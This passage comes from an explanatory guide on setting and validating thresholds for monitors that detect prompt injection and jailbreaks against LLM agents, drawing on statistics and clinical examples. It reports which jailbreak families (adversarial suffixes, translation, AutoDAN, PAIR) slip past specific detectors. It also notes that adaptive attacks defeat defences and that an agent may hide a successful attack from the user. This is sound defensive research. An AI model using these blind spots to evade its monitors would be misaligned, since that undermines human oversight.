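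With fewer than 29 attacks, the rule has no solution for a 90% target. The red team's 20 successes could support a target of 86% at most, with the threshold set at the lowest score, and that would leave none for testing. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, mention a much-used data set on two types of lung cancer. Limiting errors on the rarer type to 5% would take 59 calibration patients of that type, but the data set has only 31.

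### What the certainty costs

The rule protects recall by setting the threshold lower than usually necessary. The table shows this tradeoff in the running example for a target of 95%.

| Calibration attacks | Score used | Typical true recall | Typical clean false-positive rate | Middle 90% of teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | lowest | 98.8% | 23% | 9–55% |
| 93 | second-lowest | 98.2% | 18% | 9–37% |
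| 124 | third-lowest | 97.8% | 16% | 9–30% |
| 1,000 | 39th-lowest | 96.1% | 11% | 9–13% |
| Distribution known | – | 95% | 8.8% | – |

With 59 attacks for calibration, a typical team flags 23% of clean runs. Of that, 14 points come from not knowing the score distribution, which collecting more attacks can fix. The remaining 8.8 points come from the overlap between attack and clean scores, which more calibration data won't reduce.

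The wide range in the last column matters as much as the typical rate. A threshold set at the lowest of 59 scores depends on a single attack, and if that attack scores unusually low, the detector may flag half of all clean traffic. The recall guarantee still holds in that case, but the threshold will probably exceed the false-positive budget from step 1.

The false alarm rate can be much higher when a detector separates the classes poorly. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, used gene activity to sort 246 children with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, into high and low risk. With a 5% limit on missed high-risk patients, their method missed an average of 3.8% of them over 1,000 random splits of the data, and labelled 76.1% of low-risk patients as high-risk. A standard method without the limit mislabelled only 15.0% of low-risk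 patients but missed 30.8% of high-risk ones.

Testing can also reject thresholds that meet the recall target. Suppose the team sets its threshold at the lowest of 59 calibration scores, then requires the detector to catch all of 59 new attacks. The detector passes if the lowest of the 118 scores belongs to a calibration attack, which happens half the time. So half of the thresholds fail the test, although at least 95% of them meet the recall target. A test that uses 124 new attacks and allows up to two misses demonstrates the same recall, and 69% of the thresholds pass it.

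Under a more lenient acceptance rule, the team relies on the calibration result as evidence for 95% recall and rejects the threshold only if the test contradicts it. With 59 test attacks, seven or more misses would be hard to reconcile with 95% recall. This rule rarely rejects a good threshold, but it would accept a threshold with a true recall of 90% more than half the time. The team can choose either rule, provided it chooses in step 1.

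The team needs 118 successful attacks to calibrate on 59 and test on another 59. Collecting them would take about 2,360 attempts at the running example's 5% success rate, or about 59,000 at the 0.2% quoted for Claude Opus 5. Any attacks used for training would be in addition to these.

### Conformal calibration and the average promise

Conformal prediction, introduced earlier as a way of setting thresholds from sorted scores, needs far fewer attacks because it promises less. The standard method sets the threshold at the k-th lowest attack score with

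k = (n + 1)(1 − r), rounded down

For 20 attacks and a 90% recall target, 21 × 0.1 is 2.1, so k is 2. Recall on new attacks then averages 19/21, or 90.5%, which meets the target. The Neyman-Pearson rule gives no threshold for this target with only 20 attacks.

But that is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 20 attacks, true recall at the second-lowest score is below 90% for 39% of teams, and below 78% for one team in twenty. With 100 attacks, k is 10 and 45% of teams still fall short of 90%, but by less, with only one in twenty below about 85%.

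*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the stronger promise using two probabilities, one over the draw of the calibration data and one over the next case. Here, that means that with probability at least 95% over the draw of calibration attacks, the detector catches a new attack with probability at least r. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) calculates the size of the calibration set from the same requirement by inverting the Beta distribution of the miss rate. For sorted scores without ties, this gives the same answer as the binomial sum, so a team can get the stronger promise from conformal software if it asks for a guarantee conditional on the calibration set.

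The average promise is good enough for a company that sets a separate threshold for each of several hundred customers and cares about the total number of missed attacks, because the lucky and unlucky thresholds offset each other. A team that sets only one threshold can't rely on this offsetting. Neither promise holds if the attacks change or depend strongly on one another. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* shows that dependence among calibration cases changes the distribution of true recall, so simply shifting the average does not correct for it.

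### Methods for small samples

Several statistical methods can help a team with 20 attacks learn more from them, each by adding an assumption.

Cross-validation divides the attacks into, say, five parts, sets a threshold using four of them, measures recall on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every attack is therefore used both to set thresholds and to test one. The result estimates how well the procedure works on average for samples slightly smaller than the team's own. It doesn't give a lower bound on the recall of the threshold the team will deploy. It also assumes that the parts are independent, so variants of the same template have to go in the same part.

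Cross-validation also doesn't make a chosen threshold safer. In the simulation described above, Tong, Feng and Li chose thresholds by five-fold cross-validated error, and about half still exceeded the limit. The scores needed no training, so the average error over five equal parts equaled the error over the whole sample, and cross-validation picked nearly the same thresholds as before.

The bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so a resample contains about 63% of the original cases on average. The team sets a threshold on the resample, measures recall on the cases left out, and repeats this many times. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) describe *cutpointr*, software that does this, and apply it to a questionnaire given to 532 people, 36 of whom had previously attempted suicide. At the threshold chosen from all the data, recall was 88.9%. Over 1,000 resamples,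 it averaged 90.0% on the resampled cases and 86.8% on those left out. In 5% of resamples, recall on the left-out cases was 68.8% or lower.

This correction tends to underestimate recall, because each threshold is set using fewer distinct attacks. A resample of 20 attacks contains about 13 different ones. For a threshold at the lowest score, the average recall estimated from the left-out attacks would be about 93%, while the true average for 20 attacks is 95.2%. The estimate is a useful check on a claim of 100% recall, but it is still an average.

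Some methods also use the bootstrap to choose the threshold, by averaging the cutoffs from many resamples. This makes a cutoff in the middle of the scores more stable, but it is harmful for a threshold meant to catch every attack, because no resample can contain a score below the lowest one observed. The average is therefore always at least as high as the original threshold, so using it can lower recall but not raise it.

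Smoothing replaces the individual scores in the sample with a continuous distribution, for example by spreading each score into a small bell curve. The threshold can then be set below the lowest observed score. This method assumes that unseen attacks resemble the lowest-scoring ones in the sample, and how far the distribution extends depends on a smoothing width that someone has to choose.

A parametric method goes further and assumes the shape of the whole distribution. If attack scores are normally distributed, the team needs to estimate only their mean and standard deviation, and every score contributes to both estimates. Standard tables of tolerance limits then give the threshold. For 95% recall with 95% confidence, it lies 2.396 standard deviations below the mean for 20 attacks and about 2.03 below for 59. In the running example, 20 attacks would typically give a false-positive rate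 of about 26%, whereas the Neyman-Pearson rule needs at least 59 attacks to give the same guarantee. With 59 attacks, the parametric method's rate would be about 16%, compared with 23% for the Neyman-Pearson rule. Tong, Xia and colleagues developed a parametric method for scores that combine many measurements, to remove the minimum sample size requirement for rare diseases. It assumes that the measurements in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlations.

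These gains disappear if the assumption is wrong. Suppose 5% of attacks fall in a blind spot and score like clean runs, while the rest follow the running example. A team that fits a normal distribution to a very large sample of these attacks and aims for 99% recall would set its threshold at about 0.07. True recall at that threshold is 97.2%, so the detector would miss 2.8% of attacks, nearly three times the intended 1%, and more data would not correct the error. Twenty scores are too few to distinguish this mixture from a single normal distribution.

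Thiele and Hirschfeld tested this trade-off for cutoffs that maximise the Youden index. When scores were normally distributed, the parametric method with 30 cases was about as accurate as picking the best cutoff directly from the data with 1,000. When scores followed two skewed distributions, the parametric method gave wrong cutoffs, and bootstrapping or one of the smoothing methods did best. Red-team scores often come from a mix of attack techniques, so they may not fit the assumed distribution. A parametric threshold is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a poor basis for guaranteeing that the detector will catch the last few percent of attacks.

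### Two hundred rules for a balance test

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of warm and cold monothermal air caloric screening*, followed most of the five steps in a hospital in Shanghai. They wanted to shorten a test for patients with dizziness, in which a technician blows warm and then cold air into each ear and measures the resulting eye movements. If one ear responds much more weakly than the other, the balance organ on that side may be faulty. The full test has four rounds of air, often takes 40 minutes or more, and can cause vertigo and vomiting. The researchers looked for a rule that would let a patient stop after the two warm rounds. A missed case is a patient whom the rule allows to stop even though the full test finds a difference of at least 25% between the ears. A false positive is a patient without that difference who has to continue.

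The researchers chose the rule using data from 5,437 patients tested up to April 2025, of whom 1,952 had the difference, and set aside 2,316 later patients for validation. Each candidate rule combined a limit on the difference between the ears in the warm rounds, a minimum response strength, and a limit on eye movements that occur without any air. They tried ten, five and four options for these, respectively, which made 200 rules. They discarded every rule with a sensitivity below 97.5% and ranked the other 99 by specificity. The top rule had a specificity of 37.1%, but they picked a nearly identical one at 36.8% because its sensitivity was slightly higher. The chosen rule caught 1,906 of the 1,952 cases, or 97.6%.

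On the later patients, the unchanged rule caught 832 of 846 cases, a sensitivity of 98.3%, with a specificity of 36.3%. Performance held up well, as expected with so many cases. Choosing a single cutoff on 1,952 cases inflates the measured sensitivity by about 0.05 percentage points, though searching through 200 rules inflates it further.

But the study doesn't quite establish a sensitivity of 97.5%. As the researchers acknowledge, they applied that limit to the observed sensitivity rather than to its lower bound. To support the limit with 95% confidence, even a single rule fixed in advance could have missed at most 37 of the 1,952 cases. The chosen rule missed 46, which gives a lower bound of 97.0%. On the later patients it missed 14 of 846, which gives a lower bound of 97.4%, though 13 misses would have supported the limit.

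The researchers had also seen how earlier rules performed on the later patients, including which cases those rules missed, before they settled on the 97.5% limit and the final set of candidates. They did not use these results in the final ranking, but they warn that having seen them may have introduced optimistic bias. They call for a new study with the analysis and thresholds fixed in advance.

Such high sensitivity meant that 937 of the 1,470 patients without the difference would still have had the full test. About 24% of all patients could have stopped early, and the rule would have missed six cases per 1,000 patients. All 14 missed cases were relatively mild, and none was among the 439 with a difference of 40% or more.

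Ma and colleagues also applied criteria from a 2010 British guideline to the same later patients. The criteria missed 19 cases, compared with 14 for the new rule, and had a specificity of 37.7%. Chance could explain both differences. The search through 200 rules on more than 5,000 patients had therefore not produced a rule clearly better than the existing criteria, and without this comparison the new rule would have looked more valuable than it was.

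### Fixing the false positives first

A team can instead fix the false-positive rate and accept whatever recall results. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* gives a clinical example of each approach. A doctor selecting high-risk patients for a treatment maximises the true-positive rate within a limit on false positives. A doctor trying to spare low-risk patients an unnecessary procedure minimises false positives while keeping the true-positive rate above a minimum. The two problems are mathematically the same once the classes are swapped.

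The Neyman-Pearson rule therefore works on clean runs too. Suppose the red team uses its 2,000 clean runs to set a threshold that flags at most 1% of clean traffic, with 95% confidence. Under the rule, the threshold can flag no more than 12 of the 2,000 runs, or 0.6%. The typical threshold is about 2.49, where true recall is 69%. If the team knew the distribution of clean scores, it could use a threshold of 2.33 and catch 75% of attacks. The difference in recall is modest because the team has many clean runs.

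In this order, the attacks don't influence the threshold, so the team needs none for calibration and can use all of its held-out successes to measure recall. If the detector catches 14 of 20, the team would report "14 of 20 caught, lower bound 49%, at a false-positive rate of at most 1%". Both figures are supported, which isn't true of the figures for the red team's threshold that caught every attack.

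There must still be enough clean data to check that the detector meets its false-positive budget. Jacob and colleagues evaluate detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and showing that a detector's rate is below that level takes at least 2,995 independent clean runs with none flagged. The budget must also use the right unit, because a limit of 1% per call can allow flags in a much larger share of episodes.

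Setting the false-positive budget first makes sense when nobody knows what the attacks will look like. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) builds detectors from safe inputs alone because, it argues, new attacks keep appearing that no labelled collection contains. A high score means that the language model's internal activity is unusual compared with its activity on safe inputs. The paper reports recall on unsafe inputs at a 5% false-positive rate for six models. A recall target would be hard to calibrate for such a detector, because calibration would require known attacks, which the design avoids relying on.

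Fixing the budget first also suits a monitor whose flags block work or go to a small team of reviewers, since an overloaded team will stop reading the flags and miss attacks that the monitor caught. Fixing recall first makes sense when flags trigger a check that takes little effort, a single miss would do great harm, and the team has at least 59 independent successes to calibrate on. With 20 successes, fixing the budget first is usually the only way to reach a useful claim.

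### When no threshold meets both demands

An owner may ask for 95% recall and a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The detector in the running example can't meet both targets at any threshold. It flags 8.8% of clean runs at 95% recall and catches 75% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. More calibration data would make these estimates more precise, but it wouldn't make the detector meet both targets.

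The most direct solution is a better detector. In the running example, the mean attack score would have to rise from 3 to about 4 to meet both requirements. Adding new information often helps more than further tuning the same score. Under the same sensitivity requirement, Ma and colleagues chose a rule that used only the difference between the ears, and its specificity on the later patients was 15.6%. Adding the strength of response and the spontaneous eye movements raised specificity to 36.3%, with no clear loss of sensitivity.

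If the detector can't improve, the owner can lower the recall target to 75% and rely more on other defences, such as limiting what the agent may do without permission. A lower target is unwelcome, but the owner then knows what share of attacks the other defences have to catch. Keeping the 95% target and choosing a threshold that meets it on 20 known attacks would hide how many attacks the detector is likely to miss.

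A second review stage can make a threshold usable even if it flags too many clean runs. Suppose a slower model rereads every flagged run, confirms 98% of the attacks it sees, and clears 90% of the clean runs. The recalls of the two stages multiply, so the first stage needs 97% recall for the combined recall to reach 95%. At 97%, the running example's detector flags 13% of clean runs, and the second stage reduces this to 1.3%. That is close to the budget, but only because the assumed reviewer is excellent. The slower stage that Anthropic added for Claude Code, described earlier, reduced false positives but also let more dangerous actions through. The team has to test the stages together to measure the recall of the whole system, which is the recall that matters.

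A monitor can use two thresholds to create an undecided zone. It allows runs below the lower threshold, flags runs at or above the upper one, and refers the rest for a closer look. In the running example, a monitor with thresholds of 1.36 and 2.33 would allow 91% of clean runs, flag 1% and leave about 8% undecided. It would flag 75% of successful attacks, leave 20% undecided and let 5% through. Reviewers would read about 155 of the red team's 2,000 clean runs. If they caught nine in ten of the undecided attacks, total recall would be 93%.

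*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) shows how to set both thresholds from calibration data so that the error limits for the two classes hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The method tries every pair of thresholds on the calibration scores and keeps those with low enough error counts, after correcting for the number of pairs tried. It then combines these pairs into the rule that leaves the fewest cases undecided. The guarantee still holds if attacks become more or less common, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. This is useful for a monitor because attacks make up a much larger share of a test set than of real traffic.

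One simulation used normally distributed scores, 500 calibration cases from each class and a 10% limit on each error rate. With the class means three standard deviations apart, as in the running example, 1.7% of cases were undecided on average. With the means two standard deviations apart, 42.2% were undecided, while a rule based on the true distributions would have left 19.4% undecided. At least one error rate exceeded its limit in at most 0.5% of repetitions. A competing method, which sets its thresholds so that the observed error rates meet the limits, broke at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of repetitions, depending on the separation. Few red teams have 500 successful attacks, and with fewer the undecided zone would be wider.

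Rava and Gang count errors only among decided cases, which matters when comparing their limits with a recall target. With thresholds of 1.36 and 2.33, the running example's monitor flags 75% of attacks, lets through 5% and leaves 20% undecided, so its miss rate among decided attacks is 5/80, or 6.3%. If an agent has to act at once and undecided runs go ahead, the monitor stops only 75% of successful attacks, the same share that the upper threshold would stop alone.

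## Checking whether the threshold holds on new attacks and real traffic

A team that sets its threshold at the lowest of 59 attack scores can promise 95% recall only if future attacks come from the same source as those 59. All the bounds and guarantees described so far need this assumption, for clean runs as well as attacks. Both are mixtures of different kinds, so overall recall is

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

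where w₁ is the share of successful attacks that belong to the first family and r₁ is the detector's recall on that family. Recall changes if some families become more common, or if the attacks within a family start to score differently. The same formula gives the clean false-positive rate, with kinds of task in place of families of attack.

Clean traffic changes when a company adds a tool or takes on different customers. Those customers aren't trying to influence the detector's score, and the team can collect a fresh sample of their traffic at any time. Attacks change because attackers look for ones that work. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks in one family and 40% in another, and the first family makes up 90% of attacks when the team calibrates the threshold. Recall is then 89.5%. If attackers notice that the second family gets through more often and reverse the proportions, recall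 falls to 45.5% with the same detector and threshold.

Those attackers needn't know that a detector exists. The recall bound doesn't apply at all to attackers who do know and adapt their attacks to it, because the bound covers only attacks drawn from the same source as the sample. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Neither *Beyond AUROC* nor Kale and Vishwanath test against such attackers, so their detection figures are probably too high for an attacker who adapts to the detector.

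### When clean traffic differs from the calibration set

*Beyond AUROC* tests five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers it would normally refuse. The four main detectors use signals from inside the model as it processes a prompt. The fifth, included for comparison, measures how improbable the prompt's wording is. The study ran all five on four open chat models, for a total of 20 combinations.

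It set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With the model Llama-2, the detector MTK flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%, with one at 5.2%.

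With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the measured rate to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. MTK also had lower false-positive rates when the study calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. A likely cause for MTK and a linear probe is that their reference examples of harmless text included other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts then get low scores, and a threshold fitted to them is too low for real users' prompts.

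Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table shows this for the linear probe, with detection averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

| Model | Real harmless prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attack prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attack prompts flagged, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
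| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A team that tested the Llama-2 probe only on Dolly would expect about 95% detection at 5% false positives. On real traffic it can have one or the other. (These figures count all attack prompts, whether or not the model gave in. The study did not trust automatic judges to pick out the successes, because only 3 of 40 answers that one judge called harmful met a stricter standard on a manual check.)

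New wording and formatting alone can break a calibration. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a classifier that flags an email agent's reply if it closely matches the wording of messages the agent has retrieved. A close match may mean that the agent is passing on an injected instruction, or that the user asked for a quotation. Calibration and testing each used 192 legitimate replies covering the same four kinds of task, but the two sets had different request templates and source record formats.

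Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, which allows at most three alerts, and got none. If the test replies had come from the same source and all replies were independent, the true false-positive rate would be below about 4% with 95% confidence. The calibration replies shared 24 templates, so the real bound is higher. On the test replies, the thresholds flagged 15 of 192 (7.8%) for GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 (35.9%) for GPT-6.1 Sol. The templates and formats changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the alerts. In an earlier run, where calibration and test shared their templates, the calibrated thresholds flagged no test replies.

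The higher threshold also eliminated nearly all of the recall. An attack counted as successful if the two agents that read the reply next both carried out the planted instruction, which was a harmless sum. Luna's replies led both agents to do this in 19 of 72 attacks. DonkeyRail caught 11 of those 19 at its default threshold and one at the calibrated threshold. The area under the ROC curve between those 19 replies and the legitimate test replies was only 0.64, so no threshold could separate them well.

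These false-positive rates depend heavily on the mix of tasks. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged none of Luna's 48 ordinary acknowledgements, 2 of 48 paraphrases, 37 of 48 quotations and 31 of 48 replies that reused a template, for an overall rate of 36.5%. If a company's email were 80% acknowledgements, 10% paraphrases and 5% each of quotations and template replies, the mixture formula would give 7.5%. A team that records false positives by kind of task can recalculate the overall rate whenever its traffic changes.

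### Detection by attack family

*Beyond AUROC* set its thresholds on real prompts, then measured detection separately for each jailbreak family. The table shows MTK's results for five families and the average across all twelve.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix (SAA) | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
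| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| Split requests (DrAttack) | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| Average of twelve families | 57% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

On Llama-3, MTK flagged 74% of attacks on average but only one of the 500 suffix attacks, even though the area under the ROC curve for that family was 0.918. It flagged an average of 81% of attacks in the other eleven families. If half of all attacks were suffix attacks, overall detection would be about 41%.

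The 500 suffix prompts all contained the same request, so they might have been little more than one attack. The study therefore added 850 more with different requests. Detection rates hardly changed, at 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3, 99.9% on Mistral and 1.8% on Vicuna.

For some attack families, a small change in the threshold greatly changes how many attacks the detector catches. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of suffix attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real harmless prompts, and 100% at one that flagged 7.6%. The second threshold flagged only 11 more of the 500 harmless test prompts than the first. Which prompts happen to be in the calibration sample could therefore determine whether the detector catches this family or misses most of it.

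Other detectors had gaps too. In 11 of the 16 pairings of four internal detectors with four models, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an area under the curve of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%. At a false-positive target of 1%, no pair averaged more than 41.6% detection.

Attackers choose which family of attack to use, so a report should give the worst family's recall beside the average. When families are small, the worst figure tends to be too low by chance. If a detector's true recall is 90% on each of twelve families and the team tests 20 attacks from each, the worst family will typically show 16 of 20, or 80%. One family in *Beyond AUROC* had only 19 prompts. The report should therefore also give the number of attacks tested in each family and the lower confidence bound on its recall.

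Giving a detector examples of an attack family it often misses can worsen its detection of other families. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The study replaced 200 of the harmful ones with prompts resembling suffix attacks. On Llama-3, detection of suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of suffix attacks also fell. Redrawing the reference prompts at random alone moved Mistral's detection of suffix attacks anywhere between 0 and 100%. After any change to a detector's training or reference data, a team needs to set a new threshold and test every family again.

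### Applications the detector has not seen

Kale and Vishwanath count successful attacks on agents, which is closer to what an owner needs. Their agents work in AgentDojo's four simulated applications. For the seen-application test, they trained the probes on some tasks from all four applications and used them to screen other tasks from the same four. For the new-application test, they trained the probes on two applications and screened the other two, repeating this for all six possible training pairs.

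The table gives results for the probe that was also trained on harmless look-alikes. Each cell gives the share of successful attacks flagged, then the share of normal tool outputs flagged. In the first two columns, the threshold is set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications. In the last column, it is set to flag 1% of the new application's normal outputs, using half of that application's tasks, and tested on the other half.

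| Agent's model | Seen applications | New applications | New applications, threshold from their own traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95% / 0% | 94% / 2% | 86% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84% / 1% | 82% / 6% | 61% / 1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 100% / 11% | 93% / 7% | 88% / 3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 98% / 1% | 78% / 4% | 84% / 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 1% | 81% / 2% | 59% / 1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92% / 7% | 69% / 1% | 64% / 2% |

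Median recall fell from 95% in seen applications to 82% in new ones. Part of the 95% recall may come from AgentDojo reusing one attacker account in each application, which a probe could learn to recognise. The results for new applications use 111 to 318 successful attacks per model, but many of those attacks share a task. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the 95% interval around Gemma's 69% recall ran from 43% to 90%.

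Setting the threshold on the new application's own traffic held false positives to between 1 and 3%, but median recall dropped again, to 74%. The same recalibration raised median recall from 38% to 87% for a simpler filter that only counts words in the tool output, because the filter's old threshold was too high for the new applications. Recalibrating on clean traffic can therefore raise or lower recall, and a team has to run attacks to find out which.

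The study also reran each attacked task without the attack, which gave every attack a clean twin from the same point in the same task. In replays with four models, 85 to 89% of the pairs were identical apart from the injection. Conventionally trained probes ranked attacks almost perfectly in the standard evaluation, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 to 1.00, but the median fell to 0.87 when attacks in seen applications were compared with their twins. At the default threshold, these probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins.

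The detectors had partly learned where in a conversation AgentDojo puts its injections. A model that used only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of texts, scored between 0.91 and 0.98 in the standard evaluation. Ordinary held-out tests can't reveal such a shortcut when it works in both the training and test data. Training with the twins and the look-alikes cut the share of twins flagged to 17% in seen applications and 6% in new ones. Twins show what a detector has learned, but they can't be used to estimate its false-positive rate in use, because the team selects them to match attacks instead of sampling them from real traffic.

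### Moving a frozen threshold

A team can imitate a new kind of attack by training the detector and setting its threshold without one attack family, then measuring recall on that family, and repeating this for each family. Fomin left out whole datasets instead, using 18 public collections with about 105,000 prompts. For a probe on one Llama model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

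Much of the difference came from how such benchmarks mix their sources. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. A team should therefore leave out enough to match the size of the change it is worried about. It can leave out one template to test rewording, or a whole application to test a move to a new product.

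The threshold has to stay fixed when it is tested on new data. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, chose each detector's threshold on validation data and applied it unchanged to three new collections of prompts. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 0.954 on test prompts from the original sources and 0.748 on the first new collection. On the second, whose harmless prompts resemble attacks, a simple word-counting model did best, at 0.81.

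Their recall figures at fixed false-positive rates use thresholds taken from each collection's own ROC curve, so they show how well a detector ranks the new prompts, not what the frozen threshold would have caught. Even with thresholds fitted to each collection, recall at 5% false positives for a version of RoBERTa with added rule-based signals fell from 96% on the original sources to 59% on the first new collection. The original test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so 5% meant two of them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also picks its 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs it evaluates, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

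Reporting recall at both the frozen threshold and a threshold reset on the new data shows whether recalibrating would be enough or the team needs a better detector.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluate a commercial detector on 16 public benchmarks with a single threshold, so they can't tune the threshold to each benchmark. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the held-out predictions while flagging at most 1% of harmless inputs. Because all 16 benchmarks helped to set the threshold, a new benchmark would be a stricter test. *From Detection to Decision* tried out its procedure on 1,000 examples before the final test, and it reports results for each dataset as well as the pooled result.

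Someone then has to apply the threshold and count the errors. Xiao found that the published error rates for all 21 versions of the DonkeyRail classifier came from interpolating between thresholds on the ROC curve. Counting the errors directly changed the false-positive rate for 19 of them, in one case from 50.0% to 1.5%.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the detector is in use, false positives are easy to notice because each one blocks a run or lands in a review queue. Suppose the red team's agent handles 2,000 runs a week and the false positive budget is 1%, or about 20 a week. The team could investigate any week with 30 or more. A true rate of 1% would produce such a week about 2% of the time, and a true rate of 2% would do so about 95% of the time, so the team would probably notice a doubling within a week.

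The team can then set a new threshold from recent traffic, as long as it first removes the attacks that reviewers have confirmed. In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of clean runs and catches 75% of attacks. If attacks made up 1% of the traffic and the team left them in, a threshold set to flag 1% of all runs would rise to about 2.67 and catch only 63% of attacks.

Even a sample of the agent's own traffic can give a misleading false-alarm rate if it covers too few tasks. In one of Kale and Vishwanath's tests of Gemma in seen applications, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs on half of the tasks flagged 16% on the other half.

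A successful attack that scores below the threshold usually goes unnoticed because it looks like a normal run, and the agent may even hide it from the user. If the number of confirmed attacks falls, the team can't tell from the count whether there are fewer attacks or the detector is missing more of them.

Attacks are too rare to estimate the misses by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, although the estimate would be unbiased. If one run in 10,000 contains a successful attack and the detector catches 90% of them, it misses one attack in every 100,000 runs. A reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged runs a week would find one missed attack about every two years. Reading only the runs just below the threshold finds misses faster when the number of attacks falls gradually at lower scores. It finds few of the attacks in a blind spot, because those can score as low as any clean run.

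A second detector that works differently can give some evidence of how many attacks the first one misses. If the second finds 20 successful attacks in live traffic and the first had flagged 15 of them, the first detector's recall on that group is 75%. Attacks that both detectors miss aren't counted, so this figure is too high if the two tend to miss the same attacks. The team can also run known attacks through the live system every week to check whether an update has broken the detector, but this doesn't show how well it catches new attacks.

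### Attacks that nobody has collected yet

All these tests use old attacks, which may not represent the ones people invent next. Leaving whole families out of training partly addresses this by treating families as the units sampled. Suppose a detector with a frozen threshold has been tested on twelve families it never trained on. If the next family is drawn from the same source as those twelve, the chance that the detector does worse on it than on any of the twelve is 1 in 13, or about 8%. If the detector flagged at least half of the attacks in each of the twelve, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of new families where it will do so is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%.

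That guarantee is weak, and it rests on the doubtful assumption that the next attack family will be a random draw. Researchers test families that others have published, and people devise new ones partly because the old ones have stopped working, so the next family is likely to be harder to catch than a random draw would be.

To test the threshold under conditions closer to real use, the team can set it on attacks found before a certain date and measure recall on those found later. Repeating this every few months shows how far recall tends to drop between calibration and use. If it has dropped by 5, 12 and 8 points on three occasions, it would be careless to plan for no drop, and the next drop could be larger than any of these.

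The objection therefore rules out any promise about recall on all future attacks, but the tests are still useful. A detector that catches one in 500 attacks from a published family has failed, whatever people invent later, and the team can learn this before launch. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, so the team should report each recall figure with the attack families it covers and the date they were collected. The owner still has to assume that some unfamiliar attack will get past the monitor when deciding what the agent may do without permission.

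## Judging a published claim that a detector catches every attack

Readers of a paper or product report usually can't see the detector's scores or run new attacks on it. The counts and dates in the report are often enough to work out what can be concluded from the claim, and where they are missing, the reader should treat the answer as unknown. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, follow this rule in an audit of nine intrusion detectors, programs that look for break-ins in records of what a computer's processes, files and network connections do. One of the nine uses fixed cutoffs, with no explanation of where they came from. Moon and colleagues class that choice as opaque and do not assume that the developers tuned the cutoffs on the test.

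### Which attacks count, and how many are independent

"Catches every attack" may refer to every attempt, to the attempts that succeeded, or to malicious texts that no agent acted on. If the report doesn't say which, the reader can't infer the detector's recall on successful attacks.

The reader also needs to know what counts as a catch. ThreaTrace, one detector in the audit, raised 994 alarms on a recording of one computer. Its precision was 93.8% under its own scoring rule, which gives credit for attack items within two steps of an alarm, but only seven of the alarms were on items in its own list of attack items. Precision also depends on which list of attack items is used. The same alarms from another detector, MAGIC, had a precision of 94.4% with one published list and below 0.1% with another. Moon and colleagues do not claim to know which list is right.

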